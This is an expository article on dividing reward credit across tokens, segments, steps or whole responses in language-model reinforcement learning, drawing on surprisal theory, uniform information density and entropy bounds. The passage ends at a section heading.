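# Information density and credit assignment: rewarding tokens, sentences, steps or whole responses

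## Tokens, rewards and the problem of dividing credit

Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods for teaching a language model to follow instructions or solve problems. The model writes a response, a person or a program judges it, and a training algorithm changes the model so that responses judged good become more likely. The judgement usually covers the whole response, but the response consists of hundreds or thousands of small pieces produced one after another, and the algorithm has to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage each one. Researchers use the term credit assignment for deciding how much each part of a response contributed to its result.

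*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces, from a dataset of human preferences, two responses to a question about which tree species live longest. The preferred response first says that scientists have reached no consensus, then names the bristlecone pines of the Sierra Nevada and gives their age as about 4,000 years. The rejected response discusses soil, climate and genes but never names a species. Much of the difference in quality lies in the phrase "bristlecone pines", but the human label applies to the whole response. An algorithm that spreads the reward evenly will therefore encourage the remark about consensus just as much as the phrase that answered the question.

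Some training methods reward single tokens, while others reward phrases, sentences, reasoning steps or whole responses, and their results differ. One possible explanation comes from information theory. Some words in a text carry more information than others. After "bristlecone", the word "pines" adds very little, but many continuations were possible where the name began. Psycholinguists measure this unevenness as surprisal, which they use to predict how long readers spend on each word. If the training signal matters most where the information is, the spread of surprisal over a response might explain why one unit of reward works better than another.

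### Surprisal and entropy

A language model produces text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Yin and colleagues point out that the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 includes fragments such as "Brit", "ce" and "redd". At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The probability of the token $y_t$, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens already written, $y_{<t}$, is $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$.

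The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$h(y_t) = -\log_2 \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the policy gives the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25, their surprisals are 1, 0.15 and 2 bits, which add up to 3.15 bits. The probability of the whole phrase is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.1125, and its negative logarithm is also 3.15 bits. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a word, a sentence or a reasoning step is always the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2022) computes the surprisal of words this way because the model it uses, GPT-2, predicts fragments of words. Longer units tend to have higher totals because they contain more tokens, so any comparison between units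 has to state whether it uses the total or the average per token.

Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could come next, each weighted by its probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log_2 \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Entropy is a property of a position in the text, while surprisal is a property of the token the policy chose there. If one token has probability 0.9 and another has 0.1, the entropy of the position is 0.47 bits whichever one the policy draws, but the surprisal is 0.15 bits for the likely token and 3.32 bits for the unlikely one. A token can also have low surprisal at a high-entropy position. If one token has probability 0.5 and 1,024 others share the remaining half equally, the entropy is 6 bits, but the most likely token has a surprisal of only 1 bit. Selecting tokens by entropy will therefore often give different tokens from the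 same response than selecting them by surprisal, even though a position's entropy is the average surprisal of the tokens the policy could draw there.

A reader can respond to a word's surprisal only after seeing the word, whereas the entropy of its position exists beforehand. Pimentel and colleagues therefore use entropy to study anticipation, and *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (2023) uses the same distinction to separate responsive from anticipatory reading.

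### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward derives from people's preferences between responses. For the InstructGPT models of the company OpenAI, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes, hired labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yields a set of pairs with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe its usual form: a language model processes the prompt and the response, and a linear layer turns its internal state at the last token into a single number, $r(x, y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons, links these numbers to the preferences:

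$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, and a response that leads by 2 points has a chance of about 88%. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over all pairs. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of whole responses, so it doesn't indicate which phrase decided the comparison. The labels are noisy even for whole responses, since the InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another in only about 73% of cases.

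Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the response. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a set of open training recipes that gave a correct response a reward of 10 and any other response 0. For school mathematics problems, the program extracted the last number in the response and compared it with the known answer. A response that reached the right number by faulty reasoning therefore earned the same reward as one that reasoned soundly.

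Either way, the whole text gets a single number, and the texts have become long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a typical solution to a school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and the average for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME 2025 competition at about 23,000.

### From one reward to many tokens

The algorithms in common use are policy-gradient methods. They treat each token as an action, taken in a state that consists of the prompt and the text so far, and they move the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward $J(\theta)$:

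$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The gradient on the right is the change in the parameters that would make the token $y_t$ more probable in its context. The advantage $A_t$ scales this change and sets its sign. A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability, so a positive advantage lowers it and a negative advantage raises it.

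The advantage states how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same point. Formally it is the difference between two expected rewards:

$$A_t = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before $y_t$, $V(s_t)$ is the average reward when the policy continues from $s_t$, and $Q(s_t, y_t)$ is the average reward when it continues from $s_t$ with $y_t$ as the next token. When the only reward arrives at the end, a token's advantage is the change it makes to the expected reward.

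Suppose a policy solves a problem in half of its attempts, and a correct answer earns 1 point. In one attempt, the opening sentence leaves the chance of success at 0.5. Then a token commits the policy to a sound method and raises the chance to 0.9, and the policy goes on to finish correctly. That token has an advantage of 0.4. The advantages in the opening sentence sum to 0, and those of the tokens after the commitment sum to 0.1. The total is 0.5, which is the final reward minus the average for the prompt. The same holds for every response of this kind, because the intermediate expected rewards cancel in the sum and leave only the difference between the end and the start. Credit assignment therefore divides a fixed total among the tokens, and the dispute is over how much each one should get.

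Nobody knows the true values of $V$ and $Q$ for a large language model, however, and estimating them at every token would require generating many new continuations from each point. Zhang defines a unit's credit by comparing the outcome after the original unit with the outcome after a replacement, and notes that the quantity being defined depends on the choice of replacement and on how the text is continued. A measure that predicts the reward does not necessarily identify what caused it.

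Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for simulated robots and video games, relies on a learned estimate of $V$, known as the critic. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out how this works for text. The last token receives the score of the whole response. Every token also receives a small penalty if its probability has drifted upwards from that of a reference model. The critic estimates the expected reward at each position, and the algorithm computes

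$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that token and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually 1 or close to it. The advantage of a token is a weighted sum of $\delta_t$ and the later values, so tokens in the same response can receive different amounts of credit. PPO also limits the size of each update. It divides the new probability of a token by the old one and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow band, for example from 0.8 to 1.2.

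How well PPO divides credit depends on the accuracy of its critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that a critic accurate at every token is hard to train when only the last token has a score. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that if the critic's estimates are small compared with the final reward, most advantages in the response take the same sign as that reward, and PPO comes close to uniform credit. Because this argument assumes that the estimates are small, it explains how PPO can fail but not how often it does.

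Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, dispenses with the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 of them in the original training run, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token in the response receives this same number. If one response in a group of four is correct and earns 1 point while the others earn 0, each token in the correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each token in the others has about −0.58. If all four are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives this uniform credit from the use of a single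 final reward and a single baseline for the prompt, and describes it as a failure of credit assignment. GRPO distinguishes good responses from bad ones, but not the good and bad tokens within a response. Whether this is a defect in practice is disputed, because a token that makes no difference appears in both good and bad responses, so the updates to its probability tend to cancel over many samples. GRPO also does not require a single reward per response, and *DeepSeekMath* tested a version that scores each reasoning step.

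### Three meanings of granularity

Papers often describe a method as "token-level" or "sequence-level", but these terms can refer to the granularity of the label, the reward or the update. Label granularity is how much text a person or a checker judges at once. Reward granularity is how much text receives a single score. Update granularity is how much text the training algorithm treats alike when it changes the policy.

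The update combines the advantage with a probability ratio that PPO and GRPO keep within a band. In GRPO, the advantage is computed for the whole response but the ratio is computed for each token, which Shen and colleagues call a granularity mismatch. A later method, GSPO, removes this mismatch by computing one ratio for the entire response. According to *ESPO* (2025), this makes training less sensitive to outlying tokens but makes it even harder to credit particular positions. *ARCA* (2026) lists GSPO together with MA-RLHF, which groups tokens into larger actions, as methods that change the unit of the update but not the definition of the reward.

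The method of Yin and colleagues uses a different granularity for labels, rewards and policy updates. Its labels are human preferences between whole responses. It assigns rewards to segments, which are short runs of tokens, and starts a new segment wherever the entropy of the next-token distribution exceeds a fixed threshold. The segments don't need their own labels because the Bradley-Terry loss uses the average of their scores as the score of the response, so the reward model learns segment scores whose averages reproduce the human choices. To train the policy, the method splits each segment's score evenly among its tokens, and PPO then updates the policy token by token.

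| Method | Label | Reward | Advantage in the update | Ratio in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO in standard RLHF | response | response | token | token |
| GRPO with one final reward | response | response | response | token |
| GSPO | response | response | response | response |
| Yin and colleagues | response | segment | token | token |

An experiment that compares two rows of this table may change more than one column. For example, if rewarding segments works better than rewarding whole responses, the reason could be better boundaries in the reward or simply a more frequent signal.

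### Four views of where credit belongs

Researchers hold four broad views on how to divide the reward. Some would concentrate the training signal on positions where the policy is uncertain, since a response can turn in a new direction only where more than one continuation is likely. Others would reward complete phrases or sentences, because a fragment such as "redd" can't be judged until the word is complete. Many who work on mathematics prefer to reward each reasoning step, because a line of a solution can be right or wrong by itself. Others disagree with all three approaches and argue that one reward per response is enough, given sufficient samples, and that finer scores introduce their own errors.

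## What surprisal research says about how language spreads information

Psycholinguists, who study how people produce and understand language, have worked with surprisal for more than two decades, and much of the evidence about how it varies along a text comes from their research. That research has also led to a dispute about which units of text to measure surprisal over. The dispute matters for any training method that rewards phrases, sentences or steps.

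### Surprisal theory

The theory began with Hale, who proposed in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001) that a word is hard to process when it rules out much of what the reader had expected. Partway through a sentence, several grammatical structures may still fit the words so far. Hale used a parser that tracks these structures and their probabilities, and defined the load of a new word in terms of the total probability of the structures that it eliminates. If $\mathcal{T}(w_{\le t})$ is the set of structures $\tau$ that fit the first $t$ words, the surprisal of word $w_t$ is

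$$-\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) = -\log \frac{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}(w_{\le t})} p(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}(w_{<t})} p(\tau)}$$

The fraction is the share of probability held by the sentence structures that are still possible after the word, and it equals the word's probability in its context. The classic example is "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most readers take "raced" as the main verb until "fell" forces them to reinterpret the opening as "the horse that was raced past the barn". Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence. If the structures that continue with "fell" held only 2% of the probability, the word would have a surprisal of 5.6 bits. If the sentence had instead begun "The horse that was raced past the barn", those structures might have held 25%, which would give "fell" a surprisal of 2 bits.

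*Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2008) also derives surprisal, but from a different starting point. It defines effort as the work of moving mental resources from the interpretations a reader favoured before a word to those favoured after it. The size of this shift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Each interpretation is a structure that includes the words of the sentence, so a new word either rules it out or is consistent with it. The probabilities of the remaining interpretations must again add up to 1, so each rises by the same factor, $1/p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$. The divergence is the logarithm of that factor, which is the word's surprisal.

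The structures no longer appear in the result. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that researchers can therefore test the theory with a language model that contains no explicit grammar. They need only the probability of each word, and they predict that reading effort rises linearly with the negative logarithm of that probability.

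### Measuring the effect on readers

*On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (Giulianelli, DuSell and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to measure that effort. In self-paced reading, a participant sees one piece of the text at a time and presses a button for the next, while a computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking, the participant reads normally while a camera records where the eyes rest and for how long. Researchers then fit a regression that predicts these times from each word's length, frequency and position, add surprisal, and check how much the fit improves. They usually also include the surprisal of the preceding words, because a difficult word often slows the reader one or two words later.

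The shape of the relationship between a word's probability and the effort of reading it can help distinguish between theories. If readers prepare for likely words, effort should fall linearly as probability rises. If surprisal theory is right, effort should fall with the logarithm of probability, so equal ratios of probability should have equal effects. The review *Prediction in reading* (2024) gives an example. On the logarithmic account, words with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.1 should differ in effort as much as words with probabilities of 0.5 and 1. On the linear account, the second difference should be ten times the first. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) compared the two accounts across several datasets in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* and found support for the logarithmic one. The question isn't entirely settled, since Brothers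 and Kuperberg (2021) argued for a linear effect and other researchers have found that the shape depends on the language model.

Surprisal reliably improves predictions of reading times, but only slightly for any single observation. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2026) reports the gain in thousandths of a nat per reading time (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A gain of 0.005 nats would make the observed time 0.5% more probable under the regression.

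### Larger models and human expectations

For some years, language models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but that changed with larger models. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories (the Natural Stories corpus) and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials (the Dundee corpus). Within every family, each larger model fit the reading data worse than the next smaller one on both corpora.

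To find out why, Oh and Schuler looked at where the larger models went wrong and found that they increasingly underpredicted reading times on nouns and adjectives, especially names. A model trained on vast amounts of text may easily predict a name that still surprises a human reader. A follow-up by Oh (2023), *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times*, traced most of the decline to the amount of training data. Most models of contemporary size fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, then diverged from human expectations. A model also needed a certain capacity to match readers well, so the best proxy for a reader is a model of intermediate size.

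In May 2025, the maintainers of the Natural Stories corpus announced that its original release had matched reading times to the wrong words, off by one position. The error affects part of this evidence, but Oh and Schuler's trend also appears in the Dundee data, so it doesn't depend on Natural Stories alone. Surprisal also depends on whose probabilities are used, so a word that surprises a reader can be predictable to a policy.

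### Do speakers spread information evenly?

Readers tend to spend longer on words with higher surprisal. Researchers have also studied whether speakers take this effect on their audience into account when arranging their words. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers spread surprisal as evenly as the grammar allows. The idea comes from communication over a channel of limited capacity, where information sent too quickly may get lost and sending it too slowly wastes time. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025), in *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, trace the idea to work by Fenk and Fenk in 1980 and to several studies from the 2000s.

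The original evidence comes from cases where speakers can express the same content at different lengths. In English, they can say "the horse that she rode" or "the horse she rode". Without "that", the word "she" both signals a new clause and carries its own content, so its surprisal is higher. Levy and Jaeger found in 2006 that speakers tend to include the optional word when the clause is hard to predict, which lowers the peak in surprisal. Aylett and Turk found a similar pattern in pronunciation, with people saying predictable syllables more quickly. In both cases, speakers give more words or more time to material that carries more information.

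Spreading information evenly saves the audience effort only if effort, as measured by reading time, grows faster than surprisal. Suppose effort grew with the square of surprisal. Two words of 4 bits each would take 16 + 16 = 32 units of effort, while words of 7 bits and 1 bit would take 49 + 1 = 50, so the even arrangement would be easier. If effort is proportional to surprisal, both arrangements take the same effort. Shain and colleagues point out that a pressure towards uniformity predicts reading times that grow faster than surprisal, but their data favoured proportional growth. Their result weakens one reason for uniformity, though there could be others, such as a limit on how fast speakers can plan what to say.

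The hypothesis does worse on longer texts. The surprisal of successive tokens, plotted as a surprisal contour, rises and falls in regular ways. Tsipidi and colleagues examined texts in English, Spanish, German, Dutch, Basque and Brazilian Portuguese that linguists had divided into elementary discourse units, the smallest stretches of text that convey a complete proposition, often a single clause. Surprisal was low just before a boundary and high just after it. In German, average surprisal rose from 1.07 at the last token of a sentence to 7.06 at the first token of the next, and from 1.30 to 6.39 across the boundaries of discourse units.

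Tsipidi and colleagues also fitted waves to the contours, stretching each wave to the length of the discourse unit. The waves improved the prediction of surprisal in all six languages, even after the regression controlled for each token's distance from a boundary. Mean squared error fell from 9.91 to 9.46 in English and from 12.43 to 11.31 in German, so discourse position explains only a small part of the variation between tokens. Tsipidi and colleagues suggest that new clauses often introduce new people or topics, and that readers have less spare capacity at the end of a unit, where they must put its parts together.

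They see their finding as refining uniform information density, because surprisal can fluctuate and still keep returning to the same average. Under this interpretation, the hypothesis can still hold for long texts, but it is much weaker because many uneven surprisal patterns have a stable average. The original hypothesis is about the choices human speakers make, though researchers have since also tested uniformity in the reasoning of language models.

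### The problem of units

Surprisal can be calculated only after someone decides what counts as a unit, and even a word like "don't" can be divided in several ways. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, splits it into "don" and "'t", while the conventions of the Penn Treebank, a widely used collection of parsed sentences, split it into "do" and "n't". A rule that cuts only at spaces keeps it whole. Punctuation raises similar problems, because the comma in "1,000" is part of a number, whereas the comma in "end, he said" separates two clauses. Most studies have used whatever division came with their language model or reading data.

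Kiegeland and colleagues separate the choice of units from the choice of regions of interest, which this habit treats as one decision. Units are the pieces of text to which the language model assigns probabilities. Regions of interest are the stretches over which a researcher adds up surprisal before comparing it with a measurement. A study might use words as units and sentences as regions. Regions may overlap or sit inside one another, as phrases do in a sentence, but units divide the text without overlap.

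On this view, the tokens of a language model are an implementation detail. Common tokenizers build tokens by merging character sequences that occur often, so token boundaries reflect frequency in a corpus and need not match any linguistic division. Kiegeland and colleagues therefore convert the model to the units that the researcher wants. A set of rules $\rho$ maps every token sequence $\sigma$ to a sequence of units $u$, and the probability of $u$ is the sum over all the token sequences that produce it:

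$$p_U(u) = \sum_{\sigma:\, \rho(\sigma) = u} p(\sigma)$$

Researchers compared four kinds of unit on eye-tracking data from 46 people reading 12 excerpts from Wikipedia: GPT-2's tokens, characters, words separated by a fixed rule, and words separated by rules that depend on context. Surprisal improved predictions of how long readers spent on word-like units, but gave no significant improvement for characters, which readers rarely look at one by one. The sizes of these effects don't show which unit is best, because changing the unit also changes the number of observations and the control variables.

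Giulianelli and colleagues had already argued for computing surprisal from characters, so that researchers can use any stretch of text as the predictor. Their best example is word skipping. Readers often skip a word without looking at it directly, having seen at most its first few letters in peripheral vision. The surprisal of the first three characters predicted skipping about twice as well as the surprisal of the whole word. The right stretch of text therefore depends on which behaviour a study is trying to explain.

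### Regrouping leaves the total unchanged

Because the surprisals of tokens add up, there is a limit to what a change of units can do. If a response $y$ of $T$ tokens divides into $K$ consecutive units $u_1, \dots, u_K$, with no gaps or overlaps, the chain rule of probability gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(u_k) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log_2 \pi_\theta(u_k \mid x, u_{<k}) = -\log_2 \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h(y_t)$$

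The boundaries appear only on the left. The quantity in the middle is the surprisal of the whole response, and it is the same for every division. Take a response of six tokens:

| Units | Surprisal of each unit, in bits | Average per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tokens | 5.5, 0.5, 1, 5, 2, 4 | 3 | 18 |
| Three pairs | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Two halves | 7, 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Whole response | 18 | 18 | 18 |

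Grouping tokens into phrases or sentences puts more bits in each unit but leaves fewer units, and the response still carries 18 bits in total. If a training method works better with sentences than with tokens, the reason must be how the method uses the boundaries, or something else that changed along with them, because the total surprisal is the same.

The table also shows that evenness depends on the unit. The same response is very uneven when divided into tokens, perfectly even in pairs, and uneven again in halves. A claim that a text has uniform information density, or that one stretch of text is "dense", is therefore incomplete unless the unit is specified.

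The equation holds exactly for a response that a policy produced, because the training software records which tokens the policy sampled. Applying it to printed text takes more care, because the same word may correspond to several token sequences. If a model gives "pines" a probability of 0.20 as one token and 0.01 as "pin" followed by "es", the printed word has a probability of 0.21, and its surprisal is slightly lower than that of the single token.

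Word endings also complicate the measurement of surprisal. The letters "pine" could be a complete word or the beginning of "pineapple", and many tokenizers attach the space to the following word, so only the next token shows whether "pine" has ended. Kiegeland and colleagues warn that summing over the letters of a region leaves out the probability of its boundary. Some researchers move the probability of the space back to the word before it, which shifts surprisal between the two words without changing their total.

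Training a new model with different tokens changes the probabilities themselves. For *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power of Language Model Surprisal*, Oh and Schuler (2024) trained small models on Wikipedia with vocabularies of 256 to 128,000 tokens. "Journey" is seven tokens in a very small vocabulary and one in a large vocabulary. Even before training, vocabulary size affected how well surprisal fitted human reading times. Adding surprisal to the regression raised its log-likelihood by about 2,550 with a vocabulary of 4,000 and about 1,900 with one of 128,000. A medium-sized vocabulary splits long and rare words into more pieces, and people also take longer to read those words.

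Among trained models, a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens gave the best average fit, although the differences were much smaller in the largest models. On garden-path sentences, models with larger vocabularies generally responded more strongly to the misleading structure. Tokenization therefore influences what a model learns, especially a small one, even if it may be an implementation detail when measuring a finished model.

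### Is surprisal a theory?

*surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the success of surprisal explains anything about readers. It compares three language models that psycholinguists often use. The final predictions of two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, had a correlation of 0.92, but the models reached those predictions differently. Human-like word probabilities built up gradually from layer to layer in Pythia and changed sharply at the end in GPT-2. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that researchers can't treat the models as interchangeable, and that a good fit to reading times doesn't reveal what readers are doing. They add that the error in Natural Stories should have worried the field more than it did, because surprisal had seemed to work well on data that measured effort at the wrong word.

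Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, thinks that the first part of this argument proves too much, since any theory about what a system computes will fit several accounts of how it does so. Cotterell's own objection is mathematical. Let $d(w \mid c)$ be the difficulty of word $w$ in context $c$, with whatever values one likes as long as none is negative. Then define a language model by

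$$q(w \mid c) = \frac{e^{-d(w \mid c)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{-d(w' \mid c)}}$$

Taking the negative logarithm gives $d(w \mid c)$ plus a number that depends only on the context. If three possible words have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and their surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41 nats. Each surprisal is the difficulty minus 0.59. The construction always works, given a mild condition that keeps the model from producing endless sentences. Every possible pattern of reading times is therefore consistent with surprisal under some language model, so the theory rules out no pattern unless we restrict which models count.

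Cotterell argues that for two decades researchers supplied the restriction implicitly, by assuming that the right model is the one that best matches the text people write. This assumption implied that better language models should predict reading times better, which Oh and Schuler's results contradict. Cotterell would replace it with restrictions based on independent knowledge of readers, such as the limits of their memory. The existing correlations still stand under this objection, but we learn little from a good fit if the researcher was free to search for the model that produced it.

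Standard language models severely underestimate how much garden-path sentences slow readers down, and several researchers have concluded that surprisal can't account for the difficulty. In response, Yoshida and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on garden-path sentences so that its surprisal would match human reading times, then tested it on new sentences with different ambiguous verbs. The smallest GPT-2 model accounted for 7% to 19% of the human slowdown before this training, depending on the construction, and 73% to 83% afterwards. The training also improved the model's fit to ordinary reading on all three corpora they tried, but made it worse at predicting text.

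This is stronger evidence than Cotterell's construction, because a model built to reproduce known reading times need not generalise to new sentences. The method also had an informative failure. Readers slow down at the verb in "the reporter that the senator attacked", an effect that most psycholinguists attribute to memory, and training on such sentences captured at most 22% of the slowdown. Yoshida and colleagues still accept that their success raises the problem of falsifiability, since they obtained the right probabilities by training on the reading times that the theory is meant to explain. Their result shows that surprisal could explain garden-path effects, but leaves open whether human readers' expectations match the model's probabilities.

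This dispute is about how to explain processing effort, meaning the time a reader spends on a word or the brain response that accompanies it. Surprisal theory has no term for whether the word is true or helps answer a question. If a response about the oldest trees could name either of two equally probable species, the theory predicts the same effort for both, even though only one is correct.

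## The view that credit belongs where the model is uncertain

Dividing credit by surprisal or entropy requires an argument that connects uncertainty to results. The argument starts with tokens the policy was certain to write, which appear in good and bad responses alike and so can't explain why some responses are better than others. This can be proved as a theorem in information theory, and several training methods concentrate their updates on uncertain positions.

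### Hindsight credit

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, proposed measuring credit by looking back from the outcome. They were concerned with reinforcement learning in general, where many methods gave an action more credit for a reward simply because it was recent. Their alternative compares the probability that the policy gave an action beforehand with the probability that an observer would give it after learning how the attempt ended. For a token $y_t$ and a final reward $R$, the ratio is

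$$\rho_t = \frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, R)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \frac{P(R \mid x, y_{\le t})}{P(R \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The right-hand form follows from Bayes' rule and compares the chance of the outcome just after the token with the chance just before it. A ratio above 1 means the token made the outcome more likely, a ratio below 1 means it made the outcome less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 means it made no difference.

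Suppose a policy can solve a problem by factoring or substitution and picks each half the time. Factoring succeeds in 90% of attempts and substitution in 10%, so the policy succeeds in half of all attempts. Factoring accounts for 90% of the successes, so its ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 when the response is correct. It accounts for 10% of the failures, so its ratio there is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that a token's advantage is the average of $(1 - 1/\rho_t)R$ over the ways the response could continue after it. If a correct answer earns 1 point, factoring earns that point in 90% of continuations with a weight of 1 − 1/1.8 = 0.44, for an average of 0.4. The hindsight calculation therefore gives the same result as the usual advantage, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

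He, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* that estimating the hindsight probability for a language model would also require many new continuations or a second model that predicts tokens from outcomes. They therefore look for a quantity that takes less computation to find and sets an upper limit on the credit.

### The entropy bound

The limit comes from averaging. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the average logarithm of the hindsight ratio, over all tokens and outcomes, is the mutual information between the token and the reward. Mutual information measures how much knowing one of two things reduces uncertainty about the other:

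$$I(y_t; R \mid x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \rho_t\right]$$

This outcome information is 0.53 bits for the choice between factoring and substitution.

Arumugam and colleagues argue that credit assignment is hard because the actions of an untrained policy carry too little information about the reward. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, for example, a whole response carries at most 0.011 bits about the result on average. Researchers often blame sparse rewards instead, but adding the same constant to the reward at every step would make the rewards dense without teaching the policy anything.

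He and colleagues apply this measure to language models and derive the bound. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about the token before the outcome is known, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

$$I(y_t; R \mid x, y_{<t}) = H_t - H(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, R) \le H_t$$

The information that a token choice carries about the outcome can't exceed the entropy at that position, because the uncertainty about the token that remains once the outcome is known can't be negative. The two are equal only if the outcome would reveal exactly which token the policy chose. If the policy gives one token a probability of 0.999 and another 0.001, the entropy is 0.011 bits, so the choice can't carry more than that about the outcome on average.

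### How loose the bound is

Entropy would be a good guide to credit if outcome information usually came close to the bound. It can't do so in long responses, because a pass/fail reward contains very little information. Arumugam and colleagues show that the outcome information of successive steps adds up to that of the whole attempt, which for a response gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(y_t; R \mid x, y_{<t}) = I(y; R \mid x) \le H(R \mid x) \le 1 \text{ bit}$$

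All the tokens in a response together carry at most one bit about whether it passes. If the policy succeeds in 90% of its attempts, the limit falls to 0.47 bits.

Responses contain far more entropy than the one bit, at most, in the reward. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's reasoning model, wrote in answer to AIME problems. One token in five had an entropy above 0.672 nats, or 0.97 bits, about the uncertainty of a coin toss. In 1,000 tokens with this distribution, that fifth alone contains at least 200 × 0.672 = 134 nats, or 194 bits. At most one bit can concern the outcome, so more than 99% of the entropy must concern something else, such as wording, the order of the steps or a choice between methods that work equally well. This share grows in longer responses, because entropy accumulates while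 the reward still contains no more than one bit.

A single near-certain token can contribute very little information about the outcome on average, but the bound allows the less uncertain tokens as a group to carry all of it. In the same figures, about 29% of the tokens had an entropy between 0.01 and 0.672 nats. In 1,000 tokens, these have a combined entropy of at least 2.9 nats, or 4.2 bits, which is more than four times as much information as the reward can contain.

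He and colleagues also acknowledge that the bound applies only to averages. Suppose a policy is 99.9% certain of the right digit but writes a wrong one, so that a response that had an even chance of success is now sure to fail. The wrong digit explains the whole failure, even though the entropy at its position was tiny. A response of 20,000 tokens has many opportunities for such slips.

The reply to these objections is that entropy measures capacity. He et al. use it to mark where credit could be, not to estimate how much is there. If a policy gives "so" and "thus" a probability of one half each, and both words leave the same chance of success, the position has one bit of entropy but the choice carries no information about the outcome. This reply is sound, but it limits what the theorem can support. The theorem gives a reason to expect little credit at any one near-certain position, but it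 can't rank the uncertain positions by importance. That would require their forking value, which is how much the chance of success varies over the possible next tokens. The case for training on uncertain tokens therefore depends mainly on experiments.

### Training on the most uncertain fifth

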